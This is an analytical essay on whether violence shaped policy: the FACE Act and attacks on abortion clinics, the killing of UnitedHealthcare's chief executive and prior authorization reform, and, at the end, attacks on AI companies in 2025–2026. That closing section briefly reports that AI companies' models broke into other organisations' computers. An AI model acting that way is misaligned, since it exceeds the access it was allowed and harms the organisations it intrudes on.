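The act's supporters cited the killing. During the last House debate, in May 1994, Louise Slaughter of New York said that events since the House's first vote, including the conviction of Gunn's killer, had strengthened the case for the act. Other members also mentioned murdered doctors (Congressional Record 1994, *Conference Report on S. 636, Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act*). President Bill Clinton invited Gunn's children to the signing on 26 May and said that what happened to their father "should not have happened" (Clinton 1994, *Remarks on Signing the Freedom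 of Access to Clinic Entrances Act*).

But the act's contents fit the blockades better than the murder. Murder, arson and bombing were already serious crimes in every state, and FACE's main innovation was to make it a federal offence to block the way into a clinic. The government's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, by Days, Hunger and Stern, reports that the Senate counted one murder, 36 bombings, 81 arsons and more than 6,000 blockades and similar disruptions between 1977 and April 1993, and concluded that blockades could overwhelm the local police.

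The act prohibits using force, threats or physical obstruction to injure, intimidate or interfere with people because they provide or seek reproductive health services. It also prohibits damaging a clinic's property for that reason. Someone who blocks a door without violence faces up to six months in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to ten years if somebody is hurt, and to life if somebody dies. Clinics, patients, and the federal and state governments can sue. An amendment gave places of worship similar protection.

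Opponents objected that the act was unnecessary and unfair to one side of a moral dispute. Porter Goss of Florida thought the country needed better enforcement of existing laws. Jim Bunning of Kentucky, whose wife and two of his daughters were active in Operation Rescue, said the bill would punish peaceful protesters as harshly as violent ones. Barney Frank of Massachusetts replied that civil disobedience was illegal by definition, and that the bill left people free to stand outside with signs and try to persuade patients. Frank was right about most protests, but Bunning's complaint had some merit because the act made it a federal crime to sit in a doorway, even without threatening anyone. Carolyn Maloney of New York pointed out that the House had already voted to protect animal research facilities.

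A change of president also mattered. George H. W. Bush's Justice Department had supported the blockaders' position in *Bray*, while Clinton's attorney general, Janet Reno, asked for the new law. With Clinton in office and Democrats in control of Congress, some version would probably have passed without Gunn's death. Causes' *Bill Clinton Signed a Law Restricting Protests Outside Abortion Clinics* gives the final votes as 241 to 174 in the House and 69 to 30 in the Senate, neither of them close. The murder probably won some of those votes and sped up the bill, which may have been important because Republicans took both chambers that November and might have let an unfinished bill die.

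### Court rulings on protest

Opponents immediately challenged FACE, arguing that it violated free speech and religious freedom. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld the law because it punished obstruction and threats regardless of the offender's beliefs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and by September 1998 all such challenges had failed.

The courts were stricter about buffer zones, which keep protesters a set distance from a clinic or its patients. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld a judge's order keeping protesters 36 feet from a Florida clinic that they had repeatedly obstructed, but struck down the part that barred them from approaching people within 300 feet of the clinic without consent. In 1997 it upheld a fixed 15-foot zone around clinics in New York but rejected one that moved with each patient, because a protester could break the rule by standing still while a patient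 walked past. Colorado's law avoided this problem by punishing only protesters who deliberately came within eight feet of somebody, and the Court upheld it in 2000.

In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that kept almost everyone at least 35 feet from clinic entrances, including people who only wanted to talk quietly to patients. The state had good reason to worry about safety, since two of the 1994 murders took place in Massachusetts. But the justices said it should first have tried measures that restricted less speech, such as prosecuting people who blocked the door.

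### Whether the act reduced violence

Blockades became much rarer after the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act passed in 1994. *Abortion Clinics* (GAO, 1998), a report by Congress's auditors, surveyed 42 clinics about the two years before the act and the two years from April 1996. The number reporting any blockade fell from 27 to 6, vandalism from 36 to 19, and death threats from 31 to 16. Staff at 35 of the clinics credited the act with deterring or reducing incidents.

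These figures probably exaggerate the act's effect. Abortion-rights groups had chosen clinics that suffered badly before the act, and conditions tend to improve after an unusually bad period anyway. Local court orders and other federal laws also helped. In broader surveys by the Feminist Majority Foundation, an abortion-rights group, the share of clinics reporting severe violence also fell, from half in 1993 to a fifth in 1999, though fewer than half of the clinics replied to the later survey.

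There is no good evidence that the FACE Act prevented murders. All six killings of the 1990s after Gunn's happened after Clinton signed it. One anti-abortion representative told the auditors that the act had caused more extreme violence by driving peaceful protesters away. *The Utility of Deterrence-Based Sanctions in the Prevention of Violence*, a dissertation on incidents from 1975 to 2008, also linked the act to increases in major and minor crimes. But the act took effect everywhere on the same day, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes in 1994, and the killing had already begun with Gunn's murder. State clinic-protection laws are easier to assess because only some states passed them, and they made no detectable difference to the crimes that clinics reported.

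Blockades were probably easier to deter than murder. A blockade needs many people willing to be arrested, and a federal sentence would have put off some who were ready to pay a small fine for trespass. A man prepared to kill already faced life imprisonment or execution.

### Weaker enforcement since 2025

In January 2025 President Donald Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under FACE of blockading or invading clinics. The next day the Justice Department limited new abortion-related cases to "extraordinary circumstances", such as death, serious injury or major damage, and dropped three cases over blockades in 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to repeal the act, and the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative research organisation, has argued for repeal. FACE was still in force in October 2026, but clinics could no longer expect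 federal prosecutors to act against an ordinary blockade.

The administration says it is correcting political bias. In April 2026 the Justice Department published a roughly 900-page report accusing its predecessors of protecting abortion clinics while neglecting attacks on pregnancy centres that counsel against abortion. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Says Biden Administration Protected Abortion Groups* (2026) reported that the department would drop more cases. The department dismissed employees shortly before releasing the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One of the pardoned men later said the department had agreed to pay him a settlement (Jensen 2026, *Pro-life activist convicted of blocking abortion clinic receives DOJ settlement*).

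Just Security's *Separating Fact from Fiction in FACE Act Enforcement* responds that prosecutions rose because blockades did, and that the previous administration did prosecute attacks on pregnancy centres. It adds that by April 2026 the new leadership had brought no new cases over such attacks, although many incidents were recent enough to charge. This is a strong reply to the claim that prosecutors had ignored these attacks.

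Congress passed the act to protect clinics, but it also covers places of worship, and the department has meanwhile used that provision against protesters who have nothing to do with abortion. It sued pro-Palestinian groups over a protest at a New Jersey synagogue that was hosting an event promoting property in Israeli settlements. In October 2026 a judge dismissed the claims as inadequately argued but allowed the government to try again (Singh, 2026, *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law*).

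The National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* shows several kinds of incident rising in the first year of the new policy:

| Incidents reported by providers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death threats and threats of harm | 38 | 81 |
| Stalking | 19 | 40 |
| Blockades | 1 | 6 |
| Arson | 0 | 4 |
| Obstruction | 689 | 3,148 |
| Trespassing | 317 | 273 |
| Picketing | 48,583 | 24,733 |

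The policy very likely encouraged some of the blockades. Two people Trump had pardoned took part in one in Pennsylvania in July 2025, and a new group that included Operation Rescue's founder, Randall Terry, began a campaign of blockades in December. The policy is a less convincing explanation for the death threats, which the federation blames on heated political language and on how easily people can find personal information online.

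### How economists measured the effect on services

In the Feminist Majority Foundation's *1995 National Clinic Violence Survey Report*, 9 per cent of clinics said that staff had resigned because of anti-abortion violence. Most of those resignations followed the murders in Massachusetts at the end of 1994. By 1998 the share of clinics reporting such resignations had fallen to 4.8 per cent. These surveys do not show whether fewer women could get an abortion, because clinics may have replaced the staff who left.

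Jacobson and Royer collected records of more than 300 attacks between 1973 and 2003, including arsons, bombings, chemical attacks and murders. They matched these to counts of abortions and providers in each county up to 2000, and to monthly births.

Simply comparing attacked counties with others would give an absurd result. Attackers chose places with busy clinics, so the abortion rate in attacked counties was about four times the rate elsewhere, and attacks would seem to go with more abortions. Jacobson and Royer therefore compared each county with itself, before and after its first attack, and checked the change against what happened in other counties over the same years. In simplified form, their equation is:

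abortion rate = county effect + year effect + trend around the attack + β × after attack + controls + error

"After attack" equals 1 in the years following a county's first attack and 0 otherwise. β (beta) is the estimated effect of the violence. The county and year effects work like the firm and day effects in the study of share prices after McKinley was shot. The controls include income, employment and state abortion laws.

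The number of providers per woman of childbearing age fell by 6 to 9 per cent in attacked counties, and the abortion rate fell by 8 to 9 per cent. The declines were mainly at clinics, the usual targets, and hospitals did not clearly make up for them. The number of clinics that performed 400 to 999 abortions a year fell the most, by about a third. The largest clinics stayed open, perhaps because many belonged to national organisations that could pay for repairs and guards.

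Part of the effect probably came from fear rather than damage. The abortion rate fell even where many other clinics were still open, and attacks that caused costlier damage did not have larger effects. In the few counties where someone murdered or tried to murder a provider, the number of clinics and other providers outside hospitals fell by more than 75 per cent. But this estimate comes from only three attacks, far too few to show how much a typical murder reduces services.

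The method assumes that nothing else changed abortion services in a county just as the attack happened. Jacobson and Royer found no rise in local news about abortion before the attacks, a rise that would have suggested local opinion was shifting. They also got similar results when they compared attacked counties only with each other. Their estimates are imprecise, however. Given the standard error, the true fall in the abortion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 per cent.

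### From 1,000 abortions to the net effect

Most of the abortions that no longer took place locally after an attack appear to have taken place elsewhere. In counties within 50 miles of an attack, the abortion rate rose enough to offset about 65 per cent of the local decline. This estimate is rough, and the data are also consistent with a complete offset.

Suppose that clinics in a county perform 1,000 abortions a year, and somebody attacks one of them. A fall of 8.5 per cent would mean 85 fewer abortions a year in the county. If nearby counties made up 65 per cent of the loss, they would perform about 55 more. The region as a whole would then have about 30 fewer, equal to 3 per cent of the county's original total.

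Births provide a separate check because officials record them where the mother lives, even if she travelled for care. Births in attacked counties rose by about 1 per cent between seven and eleven months after an attack, then returned to normal. In the average attacked county, this meant about 43 extra births, against about 5,900 abortions a year. For the county with 1,000 abortions, it would mean about seven extra births in all.

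That leaves about 23 of the 30 abortions unexplained in the first year. Some women may have travelled more than 50 miles, which the estimate for nearby counties would not include, or the true offset may be larger than 65 per cent. Clinics may also have failed to report some abortions after an attack. In any case, judging by the births, only about a tenth of the women whom the violence kept from local clinics had a baby as a result. Many of the others travelled farther, paid more and had good reason to be afraid.

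Like Huntingdon's customers, most of these women still needed the service and would go elsewhere for it. The temporary rise in births occurred in places with fewer providers, where the nearest alternative was harder to reach.

The study may miss the effects of fear that spread nationwide. If news of a murder in Florida made doctors in Ohio stop performing abortions, the year effect would absorb the change, and the estimate would be too low. The number of providers relative to women of childbearing age fell by more than 40 per cent nationally from its peak around 1980, and some researchers attributed part of the decline to the violence. The attacks probably contributed, but local losses of 6 to 9 per cent in a minority of counties explain only a small part of it.

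### George Tiller's clinic

Tiller was the only abortion provider in Wichita and one of very few American doctors who performed abortions late in pregnancy. After his murder in 2009, his family closed the clinic permanently. Jacobson and Royer note that none of the earlier murders had permanently closed a clinic, perhaps because those clinics employed several doctors and did not belong to the victim. Tiller's clinic was his private practice, so it had no board or other owner to keep it open.

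The murder therefore stopped local abortion services for a time, which most of the attacks failed to do. Wichita had no abortion clinic until 2013, when an organisation called Trust Women opened one in Tiller's old building. Before then, two doctors who had worked with him joined a clinic in New Mexico that offered later abortions, but this did not help women who could not travel that far.

Tiller's murder did not change Kansas law. Legislators passed several restrictions from 2011, but they had wanted many of them for years, and Kathleen Sebelius, governor until April 2009, had vetoed some while Tiller was alive. Sam Brownback, an opponent of abortion who became governor in January 2011, signed them. In August 2022 Kansas voters decisively rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Trust Women was still operating in Wichita in 2025, despite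 almost daily protests and repeated attempts to obstruct it.

### State restrictions and the end of *Roe*

The timing of abortion restrictions does not suggest that the violence persuaded legislators to pass them. Some passed in the 1980s and 1990s, when the violence was worst, but the trend had begun earlier. In 1976, the year of the first recorded attack, Congress barred federal health insurance for the poor from paying for most abortions. The largest wave of state restrictions came after Republicans won control of many legislatures in 2010, more than a decade after the last peak in attacks. Guttmacher Institute figures cited by the National Women's Law Center suggest that states passed 44 per cent of all their restrictions since *Roe* in roughly the decade before the Supreme Court overturned it.

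In June 1992, the Supreme Court reaffirmed the right to abortion despite the six-week blockade of clinics in Wichita the year before, though it let states regulate abortion more closely. The majority wrote that overruling *Roe* "under fire" would damage the Court's legitimacy, but they meant political pressure generally rather than attacks on clinics.

The Court's membership changed afterwards. In his 2016 campaign Trump promised to appoint judges who would overturn *Roe*, and he filled three seats in four years. In June 2020 the Court still struck down a Louisiana restriction by five votes to four. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of those five, died of cancer that September, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In June 2022 the Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about a Mississippi law. All three of Trump's appointees joined the five-member majority.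 Ginsburg's death changed policy because of who succeeded her, as McKinley's had, but it did not result from an attack.

Violence might also have contributed to regulation indirectly, by making hospitals and private doctors reluctant to offer abortions. That could have left most abortions to specialist clinics, which legislators then found easier to regulate. But Jacobson and Royer found no clear effect of violence on hospitals, and abortion had been moving into cheaper specialist clinics since the 1970s anyway.

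Clinics in states with stricter abortion laws were much more likely to suffer harassment and minor vandalism, according to a 2010 survey of providers analysed by Russo (2012) and reported in Rewire News Group's *A Wink and a Nod* (2012). *A Wink and a Nod* suggests that such laws encourage the harassment, but local hostility to abortion could equally well produce both the laws and the harassment. The data included too few murders and arsons to draw conclusions about them.

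Some attackers may have turned to violence because their side was losing. Scholars often trace the militant groups to frustration at the failure to overturn *Roe*, and Jacobson and Royer found that attacks came sooner where public support for abortion was stronger. But losing does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the National Abortion Federation recorded an immediate rise in arsons, burglaries and death threats after *Dobbs* overturned *Roe*.

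State bans closed far more clinics than the attackers had. More than 60 clinics stopped providing abortions in 2023, and at least 11 more did in 2024. Women again responded by travelling, and nearly one patient in five crossed a state line for an abortion in 2023, twice the share in 2020. The bans were much harder to get around than an attack on one clinic, because a woman in Texas or Mississippi could not go to a clinic in the next county.

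### Whether violence cost the movement support

Many opponents of abortion thought the killings damaged their cause. The main anti-abortion organisations condemned them. After the Massachusetts murders of December 1994, Cardinal Bernard Law of Boston, a prominent opponent of abortion, asked for a halt to protests outside clinics. In the House debate on FACE, Bunning spent part of his time insisting that the movement was overwhelmingly peaceful, because supporters of the bill kept mentioning the murders.

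The clearest harm to the anti-abortion movement came from the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act. Mass blockades, which thousands of nonviolent people had joined, had brought Operation Rescue national attention. The murders made it harder for politicians to treat a blockade as ordinary civil disobedience, and the act's penalties then made taking part much riskier. Operation Rescue had already been losing money and members to lawsuits and jail sentences, so it would probably have declined anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

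The effect on public opinion is harder to find and was certainly not permanent. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans calling themselves "pro-life" rose from 33 per cent in 1995 to 51 per cent in May 2009, a few weeks before Tiller's murder. During those years the movement campaigned against a procedure used in some later abortions, which many supporters of abortion rights also disliked. The violence may have held down the movement's support, especially in the mid-1990s, but it did not stop the movement from electing the legislators and presidents who eventually gave it what it wanted.

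## The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, 2024

On 4 December 2024 Luigi Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson in Manhattan. Thompson ran UnitedHealthcare, the largest health insurer in the United States. The killing set off widespread anger at the victim's industry, whereas the murders of abortion doctors had embarrassed the doctors' lawful opponents. Much of the anger concerned prior authorization, which requires doctors and hospitals to get an insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. Nearly seven months later the largest insurers promised to use it less, and federal officials publicly linked the promise to the killing. However, the binding rules on insurers have mostly followed a course that legislators and regulators set before Thompson died.

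### Prior authorization before the killing

Insurers say that prior authorization prevents waste, fraud and unsafe care. It also saves them money, because they can refuse an expensive treatment or offer to drop the requirement in return for a lower price, as Sullivan, Celik and Killelea explain in *Prior Authorization Reform Heats Up*. Doctors complain that it delays care and gives them too much paperwork.

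Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own Medicare insurance. *House passes Riley-backed bill to speed up Medicare Advantage approvals* (2026) reports that these plans handled 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and refused 7.7 per cent of them (about 4.1 million), fully or in part. Patients and doctors appealed against only 11.5 per cent of the refusals (about 470,000), but insurers reversed nearly 81 per cent of those (about 380,000). Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million refusals that were not appealed were mistaken. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the share is likely to be lower than 81 per cent.

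Reform of prior authorization was well under way by December 2024. Most states had passed at least one law on it, and ten passed new ones in 2024 alone. A federal rule completed in 2023 made Medicare Advantage plans honour a new member's existing approvals for at least 90 days. Another, completed in early 2024, required several kinds of government-regulated plan to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and most others within seven days, starting in 2026. The plans also had to explain refusals, publish their approval and denial rates and, by 2027, accept electronic requests. Donald Trump's first administration had proposed these changes and Joe Biden's completed them, so the policy did not depend on one party.

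Congress had also nearly passed a law on prior authorization in Medicare Advantage. The House of Representatives approved the bill by voice vote in September 2022, and more than 300 members had sponsored it, but it stalled in the Senate after the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $16 billion over ten years. Insurers had agreed with doctors' and hospitals' groups in 2018 to improve prior authorization, and in 2023 UnitedHealthcare said it would cut its requirements by about a fifth.

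### The first weeks

The first change came within a day of the killing, on 5 December, when another insurer, Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield, dropped a plan to limit how long it paid for anaesthesia during an operation. Anthem had said in November 2024 that the limits would start in three states in February. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had demanded their withdrawal in mid-November, without success. After the killing, social media users widely shared the plan as an example of insurers' greed, and officials in Connecticut and New York objected. Anthem blamed misinformation for the withdrawal.

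The killing is very probably why Anthem retreated so quickly. Anthem might have dropped the limits before February anyway, since doctors and state officials opposed them and it had little to lose by cancelling a policy that had not begun. The limits were a payment rule rather than a form of prior authorization, so withdrawing them did not resolve the wider dispute.

Most Americans disapproved of the murder. In an Emerson College poll that month, 68 per cent called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17 per cent acceptable, but among people under 30 the figures were 40 and 41 per cent. A poll by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about eight in ten adults thought the killer was at least moderately responsible for Thompson's death. About seven in ten said the same of insurers' profits or denials of coverage.

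Many Americans were dissatisfied with the country's health care before the killing. In a Gallup poll taken in November 2024, only 44 per cent of Americans rated its quality as excellent or good, the lowest figure since Gallup first asked in 2001. Yet more than 70 per cent said their own care was excellent or good. Noam Levey, writing in Fortune two weeks after the killing, thought this contrast made large reforms difficult, because people who are angry at the system may still fear losing what they have.

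Many insurers removed executives' photographs from their websites after the killing. UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, reported spending about $1.7 million on its executives' security in 2024. Executives in other industries, including artificial intelligence, feared copycat attacks. But there is no sign that fear drove any insurer out of a market. In January 2025 UnitedHealthcare replaced Thompson with Tim Noel, who had been running its Medicare business and whose views were not obviously different.

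The killing also does not seem to have produced a protective law like those Congress had passed for laboratories and abortion clinics. Prosecutors could charge a lone gunman without one, and he had no organised campaign behind him for legislators to restrain. New York prosecutors charged the murder as terrorism, but a state judge dismissed those charges in September 2025.

Mangione pleaded guilty to two federal stalking charges on 14 August 2026 and admitted killing Thompson. The federal judge had already dismissed murder and weapons charges on legal technicalities, which ruled out the death penalty. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Luigi Mangione asks judge for 25-year sentence for health insurance CEO killing*, his lawyers asked on 5 December 2026 for a sentence of no more than 25 years. The judge is due to sentence him on 18 December and could imprison him for life. New York law limits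 second prosecutions for the same crime, and a state judge has yet to decide whether a separate murder case can continue.

At the August hearing, Mangione expressed no remorse and repeatedly brought up the health care system, according to NPR's *Mangione pleads guilty in federal court, leaving fate of state trial uncertain* (2026). By December, he had apologised to Thompson's family and told the judge that people's admiration for him was "unwarranted and misplaced", according to Percival and Miller's *Luigi Mangione Says He Is ‘Not A Hero’ As He Proposes Sentence* (2026).

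### Share prices and Reddit comments

Insurers' shares fell after the killing. *Delay, deny, and defend* (Li, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), published in PLOS ONE, measured the fall across 134 American insurance companies of all kinds. Like the study of McKinley's assassination, it used abnormal returns, which it measured against the S&P 500 and added up from the day of the killing.

| Trading days, starting on 4 December | 10 health insurers | 124 other insurance firms |
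|---|---|---|
| First 3 | −4.2% | −1.5% |
| First 6 | −6.9% | −3.5% |
| First 11 | −11.2% | −7.0% |

UnitedHealth Group's own shares hardly moved on 4 December and fell 5.2 per cent the next day. Li and colleagues think investors were reacting to public anger, which took time to show. They also studied sudden deaths of other chief executives that caused no such outcry, and found no clear effect on rival companies. That makes it less likely that insurers' shares fell simply because the industry had lost an able manager.

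Share prices fell further at insurers that were more profitable, received more newspaper coverage or paid their executives more. Shares in companies with above-average revenue growth fell about 1.8 percentage points further than the rest over the first three days. Li and colleagues also tested whether having a narcissistic chief executive worsened the losses, judging narcissism by how often he or she said "I" rather than "we" when talking to investors, and found no detectable difference.

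The results for the first three days are the most convincing. Over longer periods, the gap between health insurers and other insurance firms is not statistically significant. The non-health firms lost an average of 7 per cent in eleven trading days, even though they do not decide who gets medical care, which suggests that other news was hurting the whole sector. On 11 December members of Congress proposed a bill that would have forced large health insurers to sell their pharmacies, and on 16 December Trump criticised the middlemen that manage drug benefits, several of which belong to insurers. On 18 December, the last day in the table, the Federal Reserve signalled fewer interest-rate cuts and the stock market dropped sharply. The study measures all 134 firms over the same few days, so they are not 134 independent tests, and its simple significance tests probably overstate how certain the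 averages are.

Li and colleagues also collected 59,644 Reddit comments and classified 75 per cent of them as negative. The comments show that many people were angry, but not how common the anger was, because they came from searches for Thompson, Mangione and UnitedHealthcare and from three forums, two of them devoted to the case. The software also classified comments only by tone, so a comment calling the murder appalling would probably have counted as negative, as would one calling insurers appalling.

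Li and colleagues suggest that investors expected tougher regulation. Investors may equally have expected insurers to approve more treatment and earn less, or to lose customers, and the share prices don't show which they feared. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no new rules followed immediately. The pharmacy bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and it had little to do with the denials people were complaining about.

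### The pledge of June 2025

On 23 June 2025, 48 insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, made six promises about prior authorization. Trump administration officials had been discussing the subject with them since earlier that year. Several of the promises resembled rules that some of the insurers' plans already had to follow or would soon have to.

| Promise | Deadline | Existing position |
|---|---|---|
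| Require approval for fewer services | 2026 | No equivalent federal rule |
| Honour a previous insurer's approvals for 90 days | 2026 | Required of Medicare Advantage plans by the 2023 rule |
| Explain decisions clearly and say how to appeal | 2026 | The 2024 rule required reasons for refusals from 2026 |
| Standardise electronic requests | 2027 | The 2024 rule set the same year |
| Give at least 80 per cent of electronic approvals at once | 2027 | The 2024 rule allowed up to seven days |
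| Have medical professionals review refusals | Already in force | Insurers described this as their existing practice |

The pledge was new mainly in its scope. The federal rules applied chiefly to government programmes and to plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, while the pledge also covered the insurance that most working Americans get through an employer. But it was voluntary. Mehmet Oz, the head of the agency that runs Medicare, said when he helped to launch it, "The pledge is not a mandate".

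Oz then gave the clearest evidence that the killing had influenced policy. Healthcare Dive reports that when officials at the launch were explaining why this promise would turn out better than earlier ones, Oz said one difference was that "there's violence in the streets over these issues". Chris Klomp, the director of Medicare, was more direct, telling reporters that insurers were reacting to the shooting because the problem had "reached a fever pitch", according to KFF Health News' *5 Takeaways From Health Insurers’ New Pledge To Improve Prior Authorization*. He added that their chief executives now took security details wherever they went.

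Officials rarely say so plainly that an attack helped to bring about a change. Taft's request for a labour commission in 1912 did not mention the Los Angeles bombing. But Oz had a reason to mention the violence, because it made a voluntary promise sound more serious than the one insurers had made in 2018. He also described the violence as a sign of public anger, which had existed for years.

The pledge also had other causes. The new administration that took office in January 2025 threatened to regulate if insurers did nothing. "So either you fix it or we're going to fix it", Oz said. Robert Hartwig, an insurance expert at the University of South Carolina, thought the companies were trying to head off harsher laws. Both the threat and the motive could have existed without the killing, and insurers had made similar promises in the 2018 agreement, when nobody had been attacked. But the killing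 made the subject far more prominent, and two of the officials responsible said that it mattered. It probably led insurers to make the pledge sooner and persuaded more of them to sign.

Days later, on 27 June, the same agency announced a pilot scheme, WISeR, to extend prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which had required little of it until then. Private companies would use artificial intelligence to help decide whether to approve certain treatments.

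### What the insurers did

In April 2026 the industry's trade group, AHIP, reported that insurers had cut prior authorizations by 11 per cent, or 6.5 million. The figure leaves out prescription drugs, and AHIP did not say which services no longer needed approval or how much each insurer had cut. Mike Gartner, who runs an organisation that helps patients challenge refusals, said insurers were still disproportionately turning down the most expensive care, such as cancer treatment. If insurers mainly dropped the requirement for services they nearly always approved, the cut would save doctors some paperwork without getting many more patients treated.

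Insurers had also planned some of the cuts before the pledge. UnitedHealthcare had announced a 10 per cent reduction earlier in 2025, and Cigna had announced a set of improvements in February. The killing may have influenced both announcements, which came after it, but it could not have influenced UnitedHealthcare's much larger cut in 2023.

Oz had spoken of public dashboards tracking each insurer's progress. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* reported that none existed a year later and that his department did not answer questions about how it was holding the companies to their pledge. The 2024 rule, not the pledge, required insurers to publish figures on approvals and refusals by the end of March 2026.

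Eight of the pledge's original signatories did not join an April 2026 agreement on the technology for electronic requests. Medica, an insurer in the Midwest, said it could not yet commit to overcoming a technical hurdle. Alignment Health Plan objected to how it would have to share members' confidential records. After reporters asked EmblemHealth why it had not signed, it said it would. All eight were fairly small compared with companies such as UnitedHealthcare, and most said they still supported reform. They faced no penalty for staying out because the pledge had none.

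Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and doctor who had appeared at the pledge's launch, said a year later that it had "no teeth" and that things had never been so bad for patients. Sally Nix, who campaigns for patients, pointed out that the pledge did not stop insurers from approving a treatment and then refusing to pay for it, as hers had done with injections for nerve pain.

*Insurers’ prior authorization commitments, 1 year in*, published by Becker's, cites a September 2025 report by the American Hospital Association that 95 per cent of hospitals were spending more staff time on approvals than a year earlier. That survey came too early to test the insurers' pledge, since the first deadlines fell in 2026. The technology promises are not due until January 2027, so it is too soon for a final verdict, but nobody outside the industry has yet shown a clear improvement.

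### State laws and Congress

States went much further than the pledge. Sullivan and colleagues counted at least 18 that acted on prior authorization between January and August 2025, compared with ten in all of 2024. In Indiana, a request is now approved automatically if the insurer misses the deadline. Montana, North Dakota and Virginia restricted the after-the-fact refusals Nix complained about. Maryland and Texas barred insurers from leaving refusals to artificial intelligence, and Rhode Island suspended prior authorization for routine primary care for three years. Becker's lists at least five states with reforms taking effect in 2026.

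The killing may have won some of these laws extra votes, but its effect was smaller than the jump from ten to 18 suggests. Montana, North Dakota and Texas hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had none in 2024. Many of the new provisions extended earlier state laws or copied the federal rule, and several dealt with prescription drugs, which the federal rule had left out. State laws also don't cover a large part of the market, because federal law prevents states from regulating employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

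Congress questioned the heads of the big insurers in January 2026. Stephen Hemsley, who had returned to lead UnitedHealth Group, defended the company and said its reforms were already under way. The hearings let politicians complain about refusals of coverage, but their more immediate cause was the cost of insurance. Extra federal subsidies had expired at the end of 2025, and millions of people were facing higher premiums.

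The bill that had stalled in 2022 also came back. The new version would make Medicare Advantage plans accept electronic requests and report each year how many they approved and how long they took. It would also confirm the government's power to set deadlines. The House Ways and Means Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 15 July 2026, and the House passed it by voice vote on 2 December. LegiList's *HR 3514* (2025) shows that the Senate had not passed it by then. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

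The unanimous vote is weak evidence of a response to public anger, because the 2022 bill also had more than 300 sponsors, compared with 313 for the new one, and also passed the House without a recorded vote. The killing would have had to make a difference in the Senate, and so far it has not. The bill's lower cost better explains any improvement in its chances. It costs less now because the 2024 rule already requires much of what it contains.

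The sympathy for reform did not extend to the government's own scheme either. In June 2026 a House committee voted to block the Medicare pilot (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). But on 16 July, the day after the unanimous vote on the insurers' bill, Republican senators defeated an attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

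### Comparison with the 1990s

The deadlines and reporting requirements that took effect in 2026 would have done so even if Thompson had lived, because officials completed them before he died. Most of the state laws and the House vote would probably have happened too. An April 2026 proposal to apply similar rules to drugs builds directly on the 2024 rule, which is enough to explain it. The killing is more likely to have caused Anthem's sudden retreat and influenced the timing and breadth of the pledge, the two changes that insurers could most easily reverse.

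An earlier backlash against insurers helps show what public anger can achieve without a killing. In the 1990s many Americans belonged to health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which restricted their choice of doctor and often refused to pay for care. By 2002 the anger was familiar enough to inspire a successful film, *John Q.*, about a father who takes hostages in a hospital after his insurer refuses to pay for his son's heart transplant.

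Most states responded to the HMO backlash with patient protections such as the right to appeal a refusal of coverage to an independent reviewer. Both houses of Congress passed a patients' bill of rights in 2001 but never agreed on a single version. Levey argues that the backlash even left some patients worse off, because employers who could no longer save money by limiting the choice of doctor turned to plans that made workers pay thousands of dollars before the insurance began.

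That sequence of state laws, a stalled federal bill and company promises closely resembles what followed Thompson's death. The closest parallel is UnitedHealthcare's own announcement in November 1999 that it would stop overruling doctors' decisions about treatment, after it found that it spent more than $100 million a year on reviews and approved about 99 per cent of requests. No law required it to keep that policy, and by 2023 it again had many approval requirements, which it promised to cut by a fifth.

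## Attacks on AI companies and their leaders, 2025–2026

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026) reports that he had called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who was then awaiting trial over the killing of Brian Thompson. Attackers had struck several other targets connected with AI in the previous few months. That autumn leading AI companies accepted new safety commitments in the United States. But by then their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and those incidents explain the commitments much better than the attacks do.

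### The attacks and the prosecutions

In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to a construction site at Meudon, outside Paris, where the data centre company Equinix was building a campus for AI training. The cell accused Equinix of working with the arms industry on AI for surveillance, border control and the war in Gaza. Lubrano mentions no arrests in an analysis published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). In January 2026 another anarchist network, the Vulkangruppe, claimed responsibility for an attack on Berlin's power supply that cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The group listed its opposition to fossil fuels and AI's demand for electricity among its reasons.

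Three incidents followed in the United States within a week. On 6 April somebody shot at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. A note against data centres was found at the house, so the shooting was probably connected to the project. But Lubrano, writing a month later, named no suspect and said only that a connection had been reported.

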